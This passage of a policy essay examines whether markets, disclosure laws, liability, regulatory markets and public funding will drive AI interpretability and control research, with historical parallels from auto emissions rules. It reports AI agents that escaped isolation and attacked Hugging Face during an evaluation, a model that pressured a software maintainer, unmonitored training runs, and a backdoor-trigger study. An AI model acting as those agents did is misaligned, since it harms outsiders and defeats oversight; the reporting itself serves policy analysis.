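After the research, the chance of an accident is *p₀*·exp(−*s*/*k*). Early spending helps most, and no amount brings the chance to zero. The company's expected cost is what it spends on research plus its share of the expected harm:

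*s* + *a*·*H*·*p₀*·exp(−*s*/*k*)

A company that wants to minimise this cost keeps spending until another dollar of research saves it exactly one dollar of expected harm. This happens when (*a*·*H*·*p₀*/*k*)·exp(−*s*/*k*) = 1, which gives

*s* = *k*·ln(*a*·*H*·*p₀*/*k*)

or zero if the result is negative. When the company does spend something, the remaining chance of an accident works out to *k*/(*a*·*H*).

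Suppose the harm is $20 billion, the initial chance is 5%, and *k* is $100 million. None of these is an estimate for a real model.

| Share of the harm the company bears | Research spending | Remaining chance of an accident | Expected harm to everyone | Research plus expected harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | $230 million | 0.5% | $100 million | $330 million |
| 50% | $161 million | 1% | $200 million | $361 million |
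| 20% | $69 million | 2.5% | $500 million | $569 million |
| 10% | nothing | 5% | $1,000 million | $1,000 million |

The rest of the harm is an externality, a cost that others bear. Private incentives work fairly well when the externality is moderate. A company that bears half the harm spends less on research than it should, but the total cost rises by only about a tenth. If the company bears only 10% of the harm, research no longer pays for it at all, even though spending $230 million on research would save society $900 million in expected harm.

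Customers can give a company reason to spend more on research. If extra sales return half of every research dollar, the company that bears 10% of the harm spends about $69 million instead of nothing. This effect is the strength of the market case and explains why training on human feedback spread without a law. But the case holds only if the profitable research is also the research that prevents accidents.

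The table also shows that if the company bears only 10% of the harm, leaving it alone costs society $670 million more than having it spend $230 million on research. ICLE's advice to wait would be right only if gaining information and avoiding bad rules were worth more than $670 million.

Now suppose a law limits the chance of an accident to 0.5%. Every company must then spend $230 million on research or keep its product off the market, whatever share of the harm it bears. A company that would have spent nothing under market incentives alone will now do the research if it expects the product to earn more than the research costs.

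The outcome changes if no known research lowers the risk much, so that *k* is extremely large. Once *k* exceeds $1 billion, even a company that bears all the harm spends nothing, because research would cost more than the expected harm it prevents. If *k* were $100 billion, meeting the limit would take $230 billion. If no research worked at all, no amount of spending would meet the limit, and it would amount to a ban.

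A ban of this kind could still encourage some research. The formula assumes that the company knows what research will achieve, but real laboratories fund projects without knowing whether they will succeed. If permission to sell a product were worth $10 billion, a $100 million project with a 5% chance of finding a way to comply would be a good bet. But the company will only fund research if it sees an approach worth trying, and the product stays off the market until one succeeds.

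The calculation is least reliable for the worst disasters. A company can't lose more than it owns, so once the harm exceeds that amount, the company's share of it shrinks as the harm grows. It also isn't possible to put a sensible dollar figure on human extinction.

### Rivals and the cost of delay

Research can also reduce accidents at other companies, which creates another externality. Suppose five companies face the numbers above, each bears all the harm from its own accidents, and any safety result one of them finds works for all five. The best total for the group to spend would be $391 million, which would lower each company's risk to 0.1%. But once the total reaches $230 million, no single company gains enough from another dollar to spend it. Each would also prefer the others to pay. Rivals can use a safety breakthrough for free after one company has paid for it, which Arbel calls the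 appropriability problem.

Companies can get round part of the problem. A specialist such as Goodfire can sell the same tools to several developers. It reportedly turned OpenAI down because it thought it could be more valuable otherwise (Mowshowitz, 2026, *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*). Anthropic also publishes much of its interpretability research, which makes sense if it helps with hiring and reputation. But a company that relies on interpretability for a commercial advantage has a reason to keep its best methods secret, which leaves its rivals' models as risky as before.

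Delaying a release can cost a company more than the research itself. In the example, a company that bears 20% of the harm nets only $31 million from the research, so it does better to skip the research if the delay would lose it more than that. Anthropic took in $31 million every four hours in the third quarter of 2026. A company that bears all the harm nets $670 million, but it could lose that much too if customers left for a faster rival. The problem is smaller if the research can go on alongside ordinary development.

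Anthropic delayed training a new base model for more than a month to improve its protection against theft of the model's parameters, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says Model-Theft Safeguards Delayed Frontier Training by More Than a Month* (2026). This is good evidence that a frontier developer will give up time for security. However, the parameters are among Anthropic's most valuable property, so it would bear a large share of the loss from a theft. Market incentives should make companies careful in such cases, but they give less reason to expect care over accidents that harm strangers.

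A company's leaders may care about strangers anyway. Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, so its directors have to balance shareholders' financial interests against the interests of people the company affects and its stated public purpose. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed in October to sell shares to the public, explains that a trust whose members have no financial stake generally chooses most of the board. In the calculation, such commitments work like a higher value of *a*. Delaney and colleagues left company values out of their analysis, partly because companies might care more about profit as the stakes grew. Sharma (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing raises a costly question*, urges investors to test whether the authority to pause a release would hold if the company missed a revenue target.

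Events in September 2026 suggest how hard it is for one company to slow down. Amodei called for an industry-wide slowdown to focus on safety, and the heads of DeepMind, OpenAI and xAI joined him, according to *Safer AI through more powerful models?* (The Business Times, 2026). Soon afterwards, Anthropic was considering a new release to counter OpenAI's momentum from GPT-6 Astra, three sources told Reuters (*Anthropic considers releasing new AI model ahead of IPO, sources say*, The Straits Times, 2026). Mowshowitz reads Anthropic's share filing as a statement that the company won't slow frontier AI development by itself.

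A developer can sincerely want everyone to slow down and still think that if it slowed down alone, it would only lose customers to its rivals, so this needn't be hypocrisy. But it is a serious problem for the market case, because competition discourages each company from doing what its own leaders are asking for. A law that bound all the developers in a country would remove that conflict for them, but not for developers in other countries.

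### The agent incidents of 2026

In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking part in a cybersecurity evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. METR, an independent evaluation group, found in its *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (August 2026) that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had communicated with each other and about 700 had joined the attack. By mid-October, OpenAI had published 19 cases of misbehaviour by its agents, according to Fortune's *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (October 2026).

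Anthropic also had an incident that month, during a test by the UK AI Security Institute. The institute's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (October 2026) describes how Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 model acted maliciously against a real software project and pressured its maintainer. The institute found that no harm resulted, and the test ran without some of the usual safeguards. Anthropic still called the conduct "a severe form of dishonesty".

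A company may leave a risk in place because it bears too little of the harm, or because research does little to reduce the risk, so the incidents don't establish that both companies lacked incentives. Anthropic had long invested in interpretability and presents safety as central to its business. Its incident looks more like evidence that control is technically hard, in which case a stronger incentive might have changed little.

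The evidence about OpenAI points more towards neglect. METR reported in *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems* (October 2026) that the company wasn't monitoring its reinforcement learning runs, in which models learn by trial and error, when METR's tests began. OpenAI has since extended monitoring to every such run for its most capable models. It did this within months, so the obstacle can't have been a missing scientific breakthrough, and a rule requiring developers to monitor all these runs could have closed the gap. Hugging Face, an outsider, suffered from a risk OpenAI had taken. The incident involved hundreds of agents acting together, a kind of risk on which Delaney and colleagues had found no papers.

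The best evidence for the market case comes from the aftermath of the breaches, when an embarrassing failure created demand for interpretability that no law required. While OpenAI's staff were trying to work out how the breaches had happened, Altman and other leaders spoke several times with Goodfire, according to The Information. In November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced that Goodfire, METR, Apollo Research and Transluce would study its models and safeguards from inside the company. Goodfire's researchers will use interpretability tools to monitor and debug training runs, and Apollo will have a team of six there for four months. Mowshowitz welcomes the programme and notes that nobody was forcing OpenAI to do it.

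But OpenAI faced more than market pressure. The company said the assessments fulfilled its commitments under the White House Accord, a set of voluntary promises developers made to the government in September. Altman had also promised embedded evaluators after Anthropic did, which suggests that rivalry can sometimes raise standards. Nobody can separate these influences from commercial ones, or from a wish to prevent stricter laws.

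The response also came after the breach. Learning from accidents works when the early ones are small and someone can trace them to their cause, as in this case, but it would not help if the first serious accident were irreversible.

Mowshowitz argues that the programme falls short of the employee-level access that Altman promised in September. OpenAI chose the assessors and agreed the scope of their work with them. It may ask Apollo to remove confidential information from its reports, though not merely because a finding is unfavourable. Goodfire's findings will be mainly for OpenAI's own researchers. OpenAI has fallen short of a voluntary safety commitment before. According to Arbel, it publicly promised its safety team 20% of the computing power it had secured, but gave the team 1% to 2%.

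## The case for disclosure, liability and public funding

A government can strengthen the incentive to do safety research without specifying what the research must achieve. It can make developers publish what they do about safety, make them pay for the harm they cause, or fund the research itself. Supporters of this approach accept that nobody yet knows exactly what a mandate for understanding or control should require, but they don't trust customers to pay for enough research.

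*Trust but Verify*, a Carnegie Endowment report by Singer, Bateman, Chen and colleagues (2026), calls the lawmaker's problem an evidence dilemma. Early rules may entrench policies that don't work, while late ones may leave society exposed to serious risks. A disclosure law should ease the dilemma by producing evidence that later laws can use.

### What the disclosure laws require

California lawmakers first passed a stricter bill, SB 1047, in 2024. It would have required developers to take reasonable care to avoid catastrophic harm. According to Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026), Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it because it applied stringent standards based on a model's size without adequately considering where people used the model. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) then proposed an approach called "trust but verify", which the state adopted in SB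 53 that September.

Under SB 53, frontier developers design their own risk management and disclose the evidence behind it, and government bodies can check their claims. According to the Office of Governor Gavin Newsom (2025), companies and the public can report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services. The law also protects whistleblowers, and the attorney general can seek a civil penalty from a company that doesn't comply.

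New York's RAISE Act would originally have barred the release of models that posed certain risks, the Carnegie Endowment (2025) reported. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025 on condition that the legislature amend it. The amendment became law in March 2026 and brought the act into line with California's, according to IAPP's *The new frontier*. Illinois added a stronger check in SB 315, which requires developers to pay for an independent audit every year, as well as publish a safety framework and a report before each new model, according to Transparency Coalition's *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits*.

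In Europe, developers can follow a code of practice to show that they comply with the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models. Its safety chapter, published in July 2025, asks developers of the most capable models to assess four risks in particular: cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, loss of control, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. They report the results to the EU's AI Office.

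The duties in the three state laws concern risk assessment, safeguards, security, governance and reporting. They don't include interpretability research or any advance on existing safety methods, so a company can comply without studying how its model works internally. The EU code goes a little further, in that it expects companies to use state-of-the-art methods and encourages them to improve on these. Its examples of possible safeguards include ways to make a model's step-by-step reasoning transparent and techniques that give quantitative guarantees about its behaviour, but a company can choose other safeguards instead.

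### How disclosure might change research

The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) calls mandatory transparency the right starting point for a technology that changes too fast for detailed rules to keep up. It also argues that transparency holds developers to their safety commitments. When companies have to publish their methods, rivals and customers can compare them, and a company that does less than the others may feel pressure to catch up.

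Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law* finds that much of SB 53 codifies what the major companies already claim to do. Making these practices law has some value because a company can no longer save money by quietly dropping a precaution its rivals keep. ARI's *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025) calls for a stronger federal law, including agencies that could set formal standards and hold companies to them.

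The events of 2026 show how much a published framework can leave out. SB 53 had been in force for six months when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. METR's testers, working inside the company, later found the gap in OpenAI's monitoring. People who can examine a company's systems will often learn more than people who can only read its documents. Singer and colleagues, who support SB 53, think California still needs better evaluators and better reporting of serious incidents, and must prepare for AI that fully automates AI research.

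A disclosure law can also fail to cover important models. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, criticise laws that apply only to models trained with more than a certain amount of computing power. SB 1047 set its threshold at 10²⁶ operations. In the month of the veto, OpenAI released o1-mini, a small model that beat many frontier models at mathematics and coding but would almost certainly have fallen below the threshold. Ball and Ramakrishnan would regulate companies instead, for instance those that spend more than a certain amount on AI research each year. Their rules could then cover what happens before a model's release, including dangerous behaviour that emerges during training.

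Disclosure rules could bear more directly on interpretability if they required companies to disclose how they use it to test models before release, as Amodei suggested in 2025. The Federation of American Scientists' *Accelerating AI Interpretability To Promote U.S. Technological Leadership* describes this as helpful but perhaps too little to rank companies by their efforts. Even so, the rule would cost little and would expose a company that did no such testing. However, a company could describe an impressive method that finds very little.

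### The White House Accord

Developers have also voluntarily accepted outside auditing. On 29 September 2026, several signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence ("super intelligence" is the Trump administration's term for all AI). Reuters' *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (December 2026) reports that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX have agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December. Minimum standards for internal controls are due a month later, so the companies must choose their auditors before they know the standards.

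Anyone will be able to tell whether a company has hired an auditor, but it will be harder to tell whether the auditor can see enough to find a serious problem and can publish what it finds. Companies also face no legal penalty for breaking a voluntary promise, and OpenAI's broken promise of computing power for its safety team is a reason for caution. The Accord is a fair test of whether companies will adopt known precautions without a statute, but a poor test of whether they will invent new ones, because safety teams and auditors can do their jobs with existing methods.

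### Liability

Liability raises the share of the harm that a company bears. In the earlier example, raising that share from 10% to 50% increased research spending from zero to $161 million. A court doesn't have to know which research would help, because the company decides that.

SB 1047 would have used liability this way. Ball and Ramakrishnan explain that the attorney general could have sought damages if a developer's lack of reasonable care led to mass casualties or more than $500 million in damage. SB 53 dropped this approach. Winshell (2025), in *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line*, reports that tech industry lobbying weakened the law and that liability provisions were traded away.

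States have nevertheless taken OpenAI to court. Eight attorneys general sued on 14 October 2026, after Florida had done so in June, according to Tech Policy Press's *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (October 2026). They allege that OpenAI presented ChatGPT as safe, especially for children, when it wasn't. According to the complaints, ChatGPT encouraged delusions, gave dangerous medical advice, and assisted or failed to discourage suicide and violence. OpenAI says it has built "industry-leading age-specific protections". In November, California sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack, calling the attack a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public by building AI without safeguards* (November 2026).

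The October suits give OpenAI a reason to protect children better, but also to make more modest claims about safety. Age checks, filters and warnings might all reduce its liability without requiring anyone to understand the model. California's November suit bears more directly on control. If the state wins, other developers will probably restrict and monitor their agents more carefully, much of which they already know how to do.

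Liability forces invention only under certain legal rules. Under negligence, a company has to take reasonable care, which usually means using precautions that already exist. If it does and its model still causes harm that nobody knew how to prevent, the victim bears the loss. Under strict liability, the company pays however careful it was, so it gains from research into dangers that no existing method can remove. Strict liability would therefore encourage more interpretability research, but it would also deter some useful products.

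Negligence law can even discourage research. If a company studies its model and finds a tendency to deceive, later harm becomes easier to foresee, and a victim's lawyer could use the written findings as evidence. The company can avoid creating that evidence by not looking. Courts can correct this by treating a failure to look as negligent, but they need evidence that looking would have revealed the problem.

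A victim also has to prove what caused the harm. Hadfield and Clark (2023), in *Regulatory Markets*, ask whether lawyers, judges and juries will be able to trace the causes of a bad outcome in a hospital that uses AI. When they can't, the system's opacity protects its developer from liability. Requiring the developer to disprove causation would instead give companies a reason to build models they can explain, because they could use the explanation in their defense. In 2022 the European Commission proposed a limited version of this rule, under which courts would sometimes have presumed that a defendant's fault had caused an AI system's output, but it withdrew the proposal in 2025.

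### Regulatory markets

Gillian Hadfield, a legal scholar, and Jack Clark, who co-founded Anthropic, propose a regulatory market, in which the government sets the outcomes that AI companies must achieve and licenses private regulators to ensure they do. They think governments lack the technical knowledge to regulate AI directly, while companies that regulate themselves are not accountable to anyone.

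Self-driving cars are one of their examples. Suppose a government sets a maximum accident rate. To get a licence, a firm that wants to regulate carmakers must show that its methods will keep accidents below that rate. Every carmaker must then hire one of the licensed regulators. The regulator might collect data from the cars, use machine learning to spot risky driving, and make the carmaker fix it, and it can also fine the carmaker.

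A carmaker that finds its regulator slow or expensive can switch to another, so regulators compete on cost and efficiency. They aren't supposed to compete by tolerating more accidents. To prevent this, the government tracks accidents among each regulator's clients, and it can suspend, restrict or revoke the licence of a regulator whose clients do badly. It may also limit each regulator's market share and make switching easy, to preserve competition.

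The main attraction is that companies would profit from inventing better checks. An interpretability company could become a private regulator and win clients with a test that took days instead of months. Every developer would have to buy regulation from a private regulator, whether or not its customers cared.

Frontier AI is a difficult place to try having regulators compete for clients. Hadfield and Clark warn that two or three developers would be too few to sustain competition, and Ball and Ramakrishnan count only five to ten frontier developers in the United States. If three regulators shared seven developers, each would have two or three clients, and a regulator that refused to pass one of them could lose a third or half of its business.

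The government also has to measure the outcome. It can count car accidents, but it can't compare regulators by the AI catastrophes their clients have caused if there haven't been any. A lax regulator and a strict one would have the same record until the first disaster, and the lax one would be cheaper. Hadfield and Clark cite credit rating agencies before the 2008 financial crisis, which had no formal government oversight and were protected from liability for their errors. They also cite the US Federal Aviation Administration's underfunded oversight of Boeing before the 737 MAX crashes. An earlier paper, *Regulatory Markets for AI Safety* (Clark and Hadfield, 2020), gives more encouraging precedents, including the private certification of medical devices and Britain's approved regulators of legal services.

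The closest law so far is California's SB 813, which Governor Newsom signed on 9 September 2026. According to a California Senate press release, it sets up a voluntary framework for "independent verification organizations", which must have suitable expertise and remain independent of the companies they assess. A companion law, AB 1405, creates a register of AI auditors by 2029 and bars unregistered auditors from conducting the audits it covers.

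These laws create auditors rather than private regulators. Xinhua reports that both define a covered audit as an assessment of the controls, processes or systems a company needs to comply with state law. An auditor can therefore confirm that a company does what the law requires, but the law doesn't require new safety methods. According to a California Assembly committee's analysis, an earlier version of SB 813 would have created a state commission to write minimum standards and also "advanced safety standards" for systems that substantially exceeded those minimums. Developers might have competed to meet the advanced standards. OpenAI supported the milder laws, but the Business Software Alliance opposed even these, warning that California would fragment regulation while national and international standards were still developing.

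### Rewarding safety research

Arbel proposes catalytic regulation, which uses rewards instead of penalties. Its main advantage is political. Tax credits and government contracts don't slow developers down, so they may pass in a Congress that would reject a mandate. They could also pay for the discoveries that a later mandate would depend on.

The tax credit is modeled on the US Orphan Drug Act of 1983, which rewarded companies for developing treatments for rare diseases. Regulators approved hundreds of such drugs in the following decades. Drug companies already had plenty of money, and Arbel argues that the credit worked by changing where they spent it. In the earlier example, a 50% tax credit would have the same effect as extra sales that return half of every research dollar, so even a company that bears only 10% of the harm would fund some research.

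But the government has to know which research deserves the credit. Arbel concedes that many measures of safety also rise when a model becomes more capable, and proposes audits to distinguish safety gains from capability gains. Arbel considers it irrational for rich companies to build elaborate schemes around a modest subsidy, but a company could just claim the credit for work it would have done anyway, such as training on people's rankings of answers. The Orphan Drug Act avoided much of this problem because a regulator reviewed the results of companies' trials before approving each drug.

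Other parts of the plan depend on certification. Businesses that bought certified AI systems might get a tax credit of perhaps 10%, much as Americans got tax advantages for buying efficient appliances. Foreign manufacturers redesigned their appliances to qualify, and Arbel hopes foreign AI developers would do the same. But a refrigerator's electricity use can be measured with a meter, while Arbel's certificate would cover the interpretability of a model's core reasoning and its resistance to "deceptive alignment", in which a model behaves well to hide other aims. Arbel admits that a full set of criteria may not exist yet, and would start with common-sense ones and update them once or twice a year.

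The proposal for patents is more original. It would require a company that invents a safety method to license it to all other developers on fair terms for a modest royalty. Companies would then have less reason to let others pay for research or to keep their own results secret.

Arbel also believes that prestige can motivate companies. The Baldrige Award, which the US government created in 1987 to improve the quality of goods and services, carries no cash prize, but one analysis put its benefits at about 820 times its costs. Companies in a voluntary workplace safety programme have injury rates around 50% below their industries' averages. The injury figure probably overstates the programme's effect, because companies that volunteer are likely to be safer already.

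Arbel's central example, the Volvo seat belt, shows that a company can introduce a safety device without a mandate, but not that its rivals will adopt it without one. By Arbel's account, three-point belts took decades to become universal, and Congress had required seat belts in new cars in the meantime. Arbel also doesn't mention any tax credit or prize behind Volvo's belt, so the example doesn't show that those incentives work.

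### Public money for interpretability

Governments can also fund the research directly, though they can't easily outspend the companies. Clark and Hadfield note that in 2017 Alphabet, Google's parent company, spent $16.5 billion on research and development, while the US National Science Foundation spent about $6 billion. Public money therefore does the most good in areas that companies neglect.

From 2017 to 2021, the US military's research agency, DARPA, paid about a dozen teams under its Explainable AI programme to build systems that could explain their outputs while remaining accurate. The teams tested many of the explanations on users, to see whether they understood a system better, trusted it appropriately and did their tasks well. An explanation can help with all of this without accurately describing how the system produced its output. Most of the work also concerned systems such as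 image classifiers, which are narrower than today's frontier models.

Newer public programmes address interpretability and control more directly. The White House's *America's AI Action Plan* of July 2025, which Arbel considers strongly deregulatory, also called for a DARPA-led programme on interpretability, control and robustness. In the same month, the UK AI Security Institute launched the Alignment Project, a £15 million international research fund. ARIA, a British agency for high-risk research, had earlier committed £59 million to Safeguarded AI, which seeks mathematical guarantees of the kind Russell favours. These sums are useful for academic research but smaller than the $150 million that Goodfire alone raised in one funding round.

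The Federation of American Scientists' memo recommends making interpretability a strategic priority in the US government's research plan and funding it through grants, prizes and tax credits. It also suggests advance market commitments, in which a government promises to buy a product if somebody develops it. Federal agencies would form research partnerships with AI companies and interpretability groups to find weaknesses in systems by attacking them, then use interpretability to fix those weaknesses. Agencies buying AI for high-stakes work would prefer interpretable systems, and could count poor understanding of a system as part of its cost.

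Like mandates, prizes, purchase commitments and procurement preferences require somebody to decide whether a system is interpretable enough. The memo accepts that ranking systems is hard today and that standard measures may be premature. Grants don't need such a test. A government can fund several promising ideas, including ones that contradict each other, and let researchers find out which work. This is useful while researchers still disagree about whether individual neurons are understandable. The drawback is that grants pay for research whether or not it succeeds, and nobody has to use the results.

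### Small copies for outside researchers

Outside researchers also need models to study. *Require Frontier AI Labs To Release Small "Analog" Models* (Upadhyay, Bandi, Oozeer and colleagues, 2025) proposes that any company that releases a frontier model should also release, within one to three months, a small version that anyone could download and examine. The small model would have 0.5% to 5% as many parameters as the original. The company would train it on the same data and then train it to imitate the original, a process called distillation.

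This requirement is binding, but it doesn't force companies to develop new technology, since they already know how to make small models. It would let many more people do the research. The proposal estimates the direct cost at $92,759, or roughly 0.1% of the cost of training a frontier model. That estimate is for an analog with 8 billion parameters, which meets the size rule only if the original model has between 160 billion and 1.6 trillion.

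The plan works only if discoveries about the small model also hold for the large one. Oozeer and colleagues planted a hidden trigger in a model with 0.5 billion parameters, so that a certain input set off harmful behaviour. They then found a steering vector, a pattern that changes a model's behaviour when added to its internal activity, that almost eliminated this behaviour. When they translated the vector for models with 1.5 billion and 3 billion parameters, it cut the trigger's success rate from about 100% to under 5%. Lee and colleagues also moved steering vectors from models with 1 billion or 3 billion parameters to one with 8 billion.

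These results are encouraging, but the larger models were at most eight times the size of the smaller ones. Under the proposed rule, a frontier model would be 20 to 200 times the size of its analog. Upadhyay and colleagues, who all work at the AI company Martian, acknowledge that large models may behave in ways that small ones don't. Safety researchers worry most about such behaviour. They can't learn much about why a model broke into another company's computers by studying one too weak to do so.

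The proposal cites Meta's open Llama models as a precedent, since more than 60 peer-reviewed studies have used them to develop safety or interpretability tools. These studies show that researchers will use open models, but researchers already have some, so the mandate would add most where a closed model's training had produced something unusual that was preserved in the small copy. The proposal recommends starting with a year of voluntary releases, which could show how often that happens before a government makes them compulsory.

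## What happened when other industries were told to invent

Whether a mandate for understandable and controllable AI would work depends partly on how companies respond when a government orders something they can't yet make. Carmakers, gun makers and steamboat owners have faced rules that came before the technology or science was ready, with very different results. These few cases can't show how often mandates succeed, but comparing them can help explain why some do and others don't.

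### The Clean Air Act of 1970

Car exhaust was a known problem long before Congress acted. In 1951 the chemist A. J. Haagen-Smit demonstrated that vehicles were a main source of Southern California's smog. American carmakers formed a joint research committee in 1955, and two years later its engineers reported that the most promising remedy was the catalytic converter, an exhaust device that turns harmful gases into harmless ones. Other industries could already buy converters. But *Case Study of the Innovation Process* (Dexter, 1979) reports that the carmakers didn't seriously consider them for mass production until the late 1960s.

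By then the industry thought it had done enough. Johnson (2016), in *Environmental regulation and technological development in the U.S. auto industry*, describes a 1969 paper by Charles Heinen, Chrysler's director of emission control, titled "We've done the job—What's next?" Heinen doubted that exhaust was much of a health problem and put the cost of developing further controls at $10 billion. Phil Myers, an engineering professor who led the Society of Automotive Engineers, disagreed. He argued that regulation was necessary because individual drivers would not voluntarily pay extra for a cleaner car, even if society needed one. Exhaust is an externality because most of the people who breathe it are outside the car.

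The Clean Air Act of 1970 required new cars to emit about 90% less carbon monoxide and hydrocarbons (mostly unburned fuel) by the 1975 model year, and 90% less nitrogen oxides by 1976. The limits were 3.4 grams per mile for carbon monoxide, 0.41 for hydrocarbons and 0.4 for nitrogen oxides. No car in production could meet them, and the Act didn't require any particular device. According to the National Research Council's *State and Federal Standards for Mobile-Source Emissions* (2006), the Act's chief sponsor, Senator Edmund Muskie, accepted that industries might have to do "what seems to be impossible at the present time". Lee Iacocca of Ford warned of "irreparable damage to the American economy".

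The Act let the head of the new Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) postpone the limits for one year if carmakers had tried in good faith and failed. A longer delay needed a vote of Congress. Five manufacturers applied for the postponement, and at hearings in spring 1972 the carmakers said the technology wasn't ready for mass production. Engelhard, which made catalysts, contradicted them. It had road-tested a converter that met the 1975 limits for 25,000 miles, half the distance the law required. Ford, Engelhard's partner in the project, objected that the test had used lead-free petrol and a special oil that drivers would not be able to buy in 1975.

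The EPA refused the postponement. Later that year, Engelhard announced that a converter had lasted the full 50,000 miles, and the EPA certified a Honda engine that met the 1975 limits without a converter.

Since 1969 a legal settlement had barred the carmakers from sharing research on emissions, so nobody knew how far the technology had come. Vinsel, in *Establishing the State of the Art*, argues that the EPA's own assessments and hearings from 1972 to 1975 supplied the missing knowledge. Suppliers took a risk by testifying. Engelhard's officials said that Chrysler had dropped the company to punish it for contradicting Chrysler in public, while Chrysler said it had changed suppliers for economic reasons. AI evaluators who depend on developers for access and income could face a similar risk.

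The carmakers then went to court, and the court ordered the EPA to hold new hearings. In April 1973 the agency granted the one-year delay but set interim limits strict enough to push most manufacturers towards converters. Ford and Chrysler asked Congress for weaker limits. General Motors undercut them by testifying that its converters were ready and would save enough fuel to cover their $150 price. One observer estimated that the company had spent $215 million on developing them, so it had come to benefit from the rule. The share of new cars with converters for carbon monoxide and hydrocarbons rose from zero in the 1974 model year to 81% in the 1975 model year.

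The government also had to change the fuel, which no carmaker could have arranged alone. Oil companies added lead to petrol to stop engines knocking, and lead ruins the catalyst. According to *Policy Evolution Under the Clean Air Act*, the EPA introduced rules in 1974 that required unleaded petrol in new cars with converters.

### The harder problem of nitrogen oxides

The early converters did nothing about nitrogen oxides, which form when fuel burns very hot. Engine changes that helped burn hydrocarbons more completely had also increased nitrogen oxide emissions. A three-way converter can deal with all three pollutants, but only if the engine burns about 14.5 parts of air to one part of fuel. With more air, the converter stops breaking down nitrogen oxides, and with more fuel, it lets hydrocarbons and carbon monoxide through.

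Volvo, Saab, Engelhard and the German supplier Bosch solved this with an oxygen sensor in the exhaust, linked to electronics that continually adjusted the mixture. In early 1975, a General Motors vice president was still calling the three-way converter "a theoretical possibility". In June 1976, California's air regulator announced that test Volvos had averaged 0.17 grams of nitrogen oxides per mile, less than half the limit that American carmakers were fighting and said was impossible to meet. The cars also got better mileage than Volvo's dirtier models.

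Congress was then debating whether to delay the limits until 1985 and perhaps drop the nitrogen oxide limit. Dexter thinks Congress might well have weakened them if foreign manufacturers hadn't demonstrated the system. In 1977 Congress compromised by delaying the hydrocarbon limit until 1980 and the carbon monoxide limit until 1981, and relaxing the nitrogen oxide limit from 0.4 to 1.0. By 1981, 69% of new cars had a three-way converter, fuel injection or both, up from 5% the year before.

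Later rules kept lowering the nitrogen oxide limit:

| Limit for new cars (grams per mile) | When it took effect |
|---|---|
| 3.1 | 1975 |
| 2.0 | 1977, according to Dexter; 1979, according to Johnson |
| 1.0 | 1981 |
| 0.6 | 1994 |
| 0.3 | 2001, under a voluntary agreement with carmakers |
| 0.07 | 2004 |

The total reduction is about 98%, but it took a long time. The original Act had required 0.4 by 1976, and the national limit stayed well above that throughout the 1980s. The rules also led engineers, who had begun by bolting devices onto the exhaust, to manage the whole combustion process electronically. Nobody had planned this change, which Johnson credits with making cars more reliable as well as cleaner.

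### How much of it was invention

The Clean Air Act is probably the best evidence for technology forcing, but Congress was building on existing technology. The National Research Council counts a standard as technology-forcing only if an experiment or pilot has already shown that the technology is feasible. Converters for carbon monoxide and hydrocarbons had reached that stage by 1970, but carmakers lacked a reason to make them durable and cheap enough for millions of cars. They had known about converters for more than a decade without fitting them, so it is hard to believe that the market would have produced the same result by 1975.

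The three-way system was closer to a real invention. One supplier proposed such a device in 1973, three years after the Act, and it needed a new kind of sensor and control. This part of the mandate was also delayed the longest and weakened the most.

A performance standard can still favour one technology over another. Taylor, Rubin and Hounshell (2005) observe that regulation both creates and destroys demand for environmental technologies. Chrysler's "lean-burn" engine saved fuel and met the interim limits on carbon monoxide and hydrocarbons without a converter, but it couldn't meet the coming limit on nitrogen oxides by itself. Chrysler cut its plans for the 1976 model year from 200,000 cars to 65,000. Some observers suspected that the cut was due more to regulation than to engineering trouble.

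The industry's predictions of ruin were badly wrong. The EPA later estimated that the 90% reduction had cost about $746 per vehicle, a real expense but no threat to the American economy. *Technology Forcing* (1990), a legal commentary, argues that advocates' cost estimates are systematically biased, and that lawyers and lobbyists cost a company much less than pollution control. A regulator should expect AI developers to overstate the cost of compliance and campaigners to understate it.

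In *Union Electric Company v. Environmental Protection Agency* (1976), an electricity company objected that a state could shut down a power station for missing an emissions limit that no feasible commercial technology could meet. The Supreme Court upheld the law, and states could go on setting such limits where they needed them to meet national air quality standards. American law therefore allows a legislature to demand what industry can't yet do, if it says so clearly.

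### Airbags and the seat-belt interlock

Also in 1970, the national highway safety agency ordered the same carmakers to install passive restraints, which protect people who take no action themselves, in the front seats by July 1973. The rule was a performance standard that required a dummy to come through a frontal crash at up to 30 miles per hour without certain injuries. Officials expected carmakers to meet it with airbags. Lee, Hounshell and Veloso (2007), in *Innovation and Technology Policy*, call the two federal mandates close to an ideal natural experiment, because the same industry received both in the same year and the results were so different.

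General Motors put airbags in 1,000 Chevrolets for testing and then offered them as an option. It ordered 100,000 sensor systems but sold only about 10,000 cars with airbags from 1974 to 1976, and then stopped offering them. Ford preferred an interlock, which prevented a car from starting until the people in front had buckled their seat belts. The agency had accepted this as an alternative in 1971, and it became common on 1974 models. Drivers hated it, and before the end of 1974 Congress forbade the agency to require interlocks. In 1988, Chrysler became the first company to make airbags standard in all its domestic cars.

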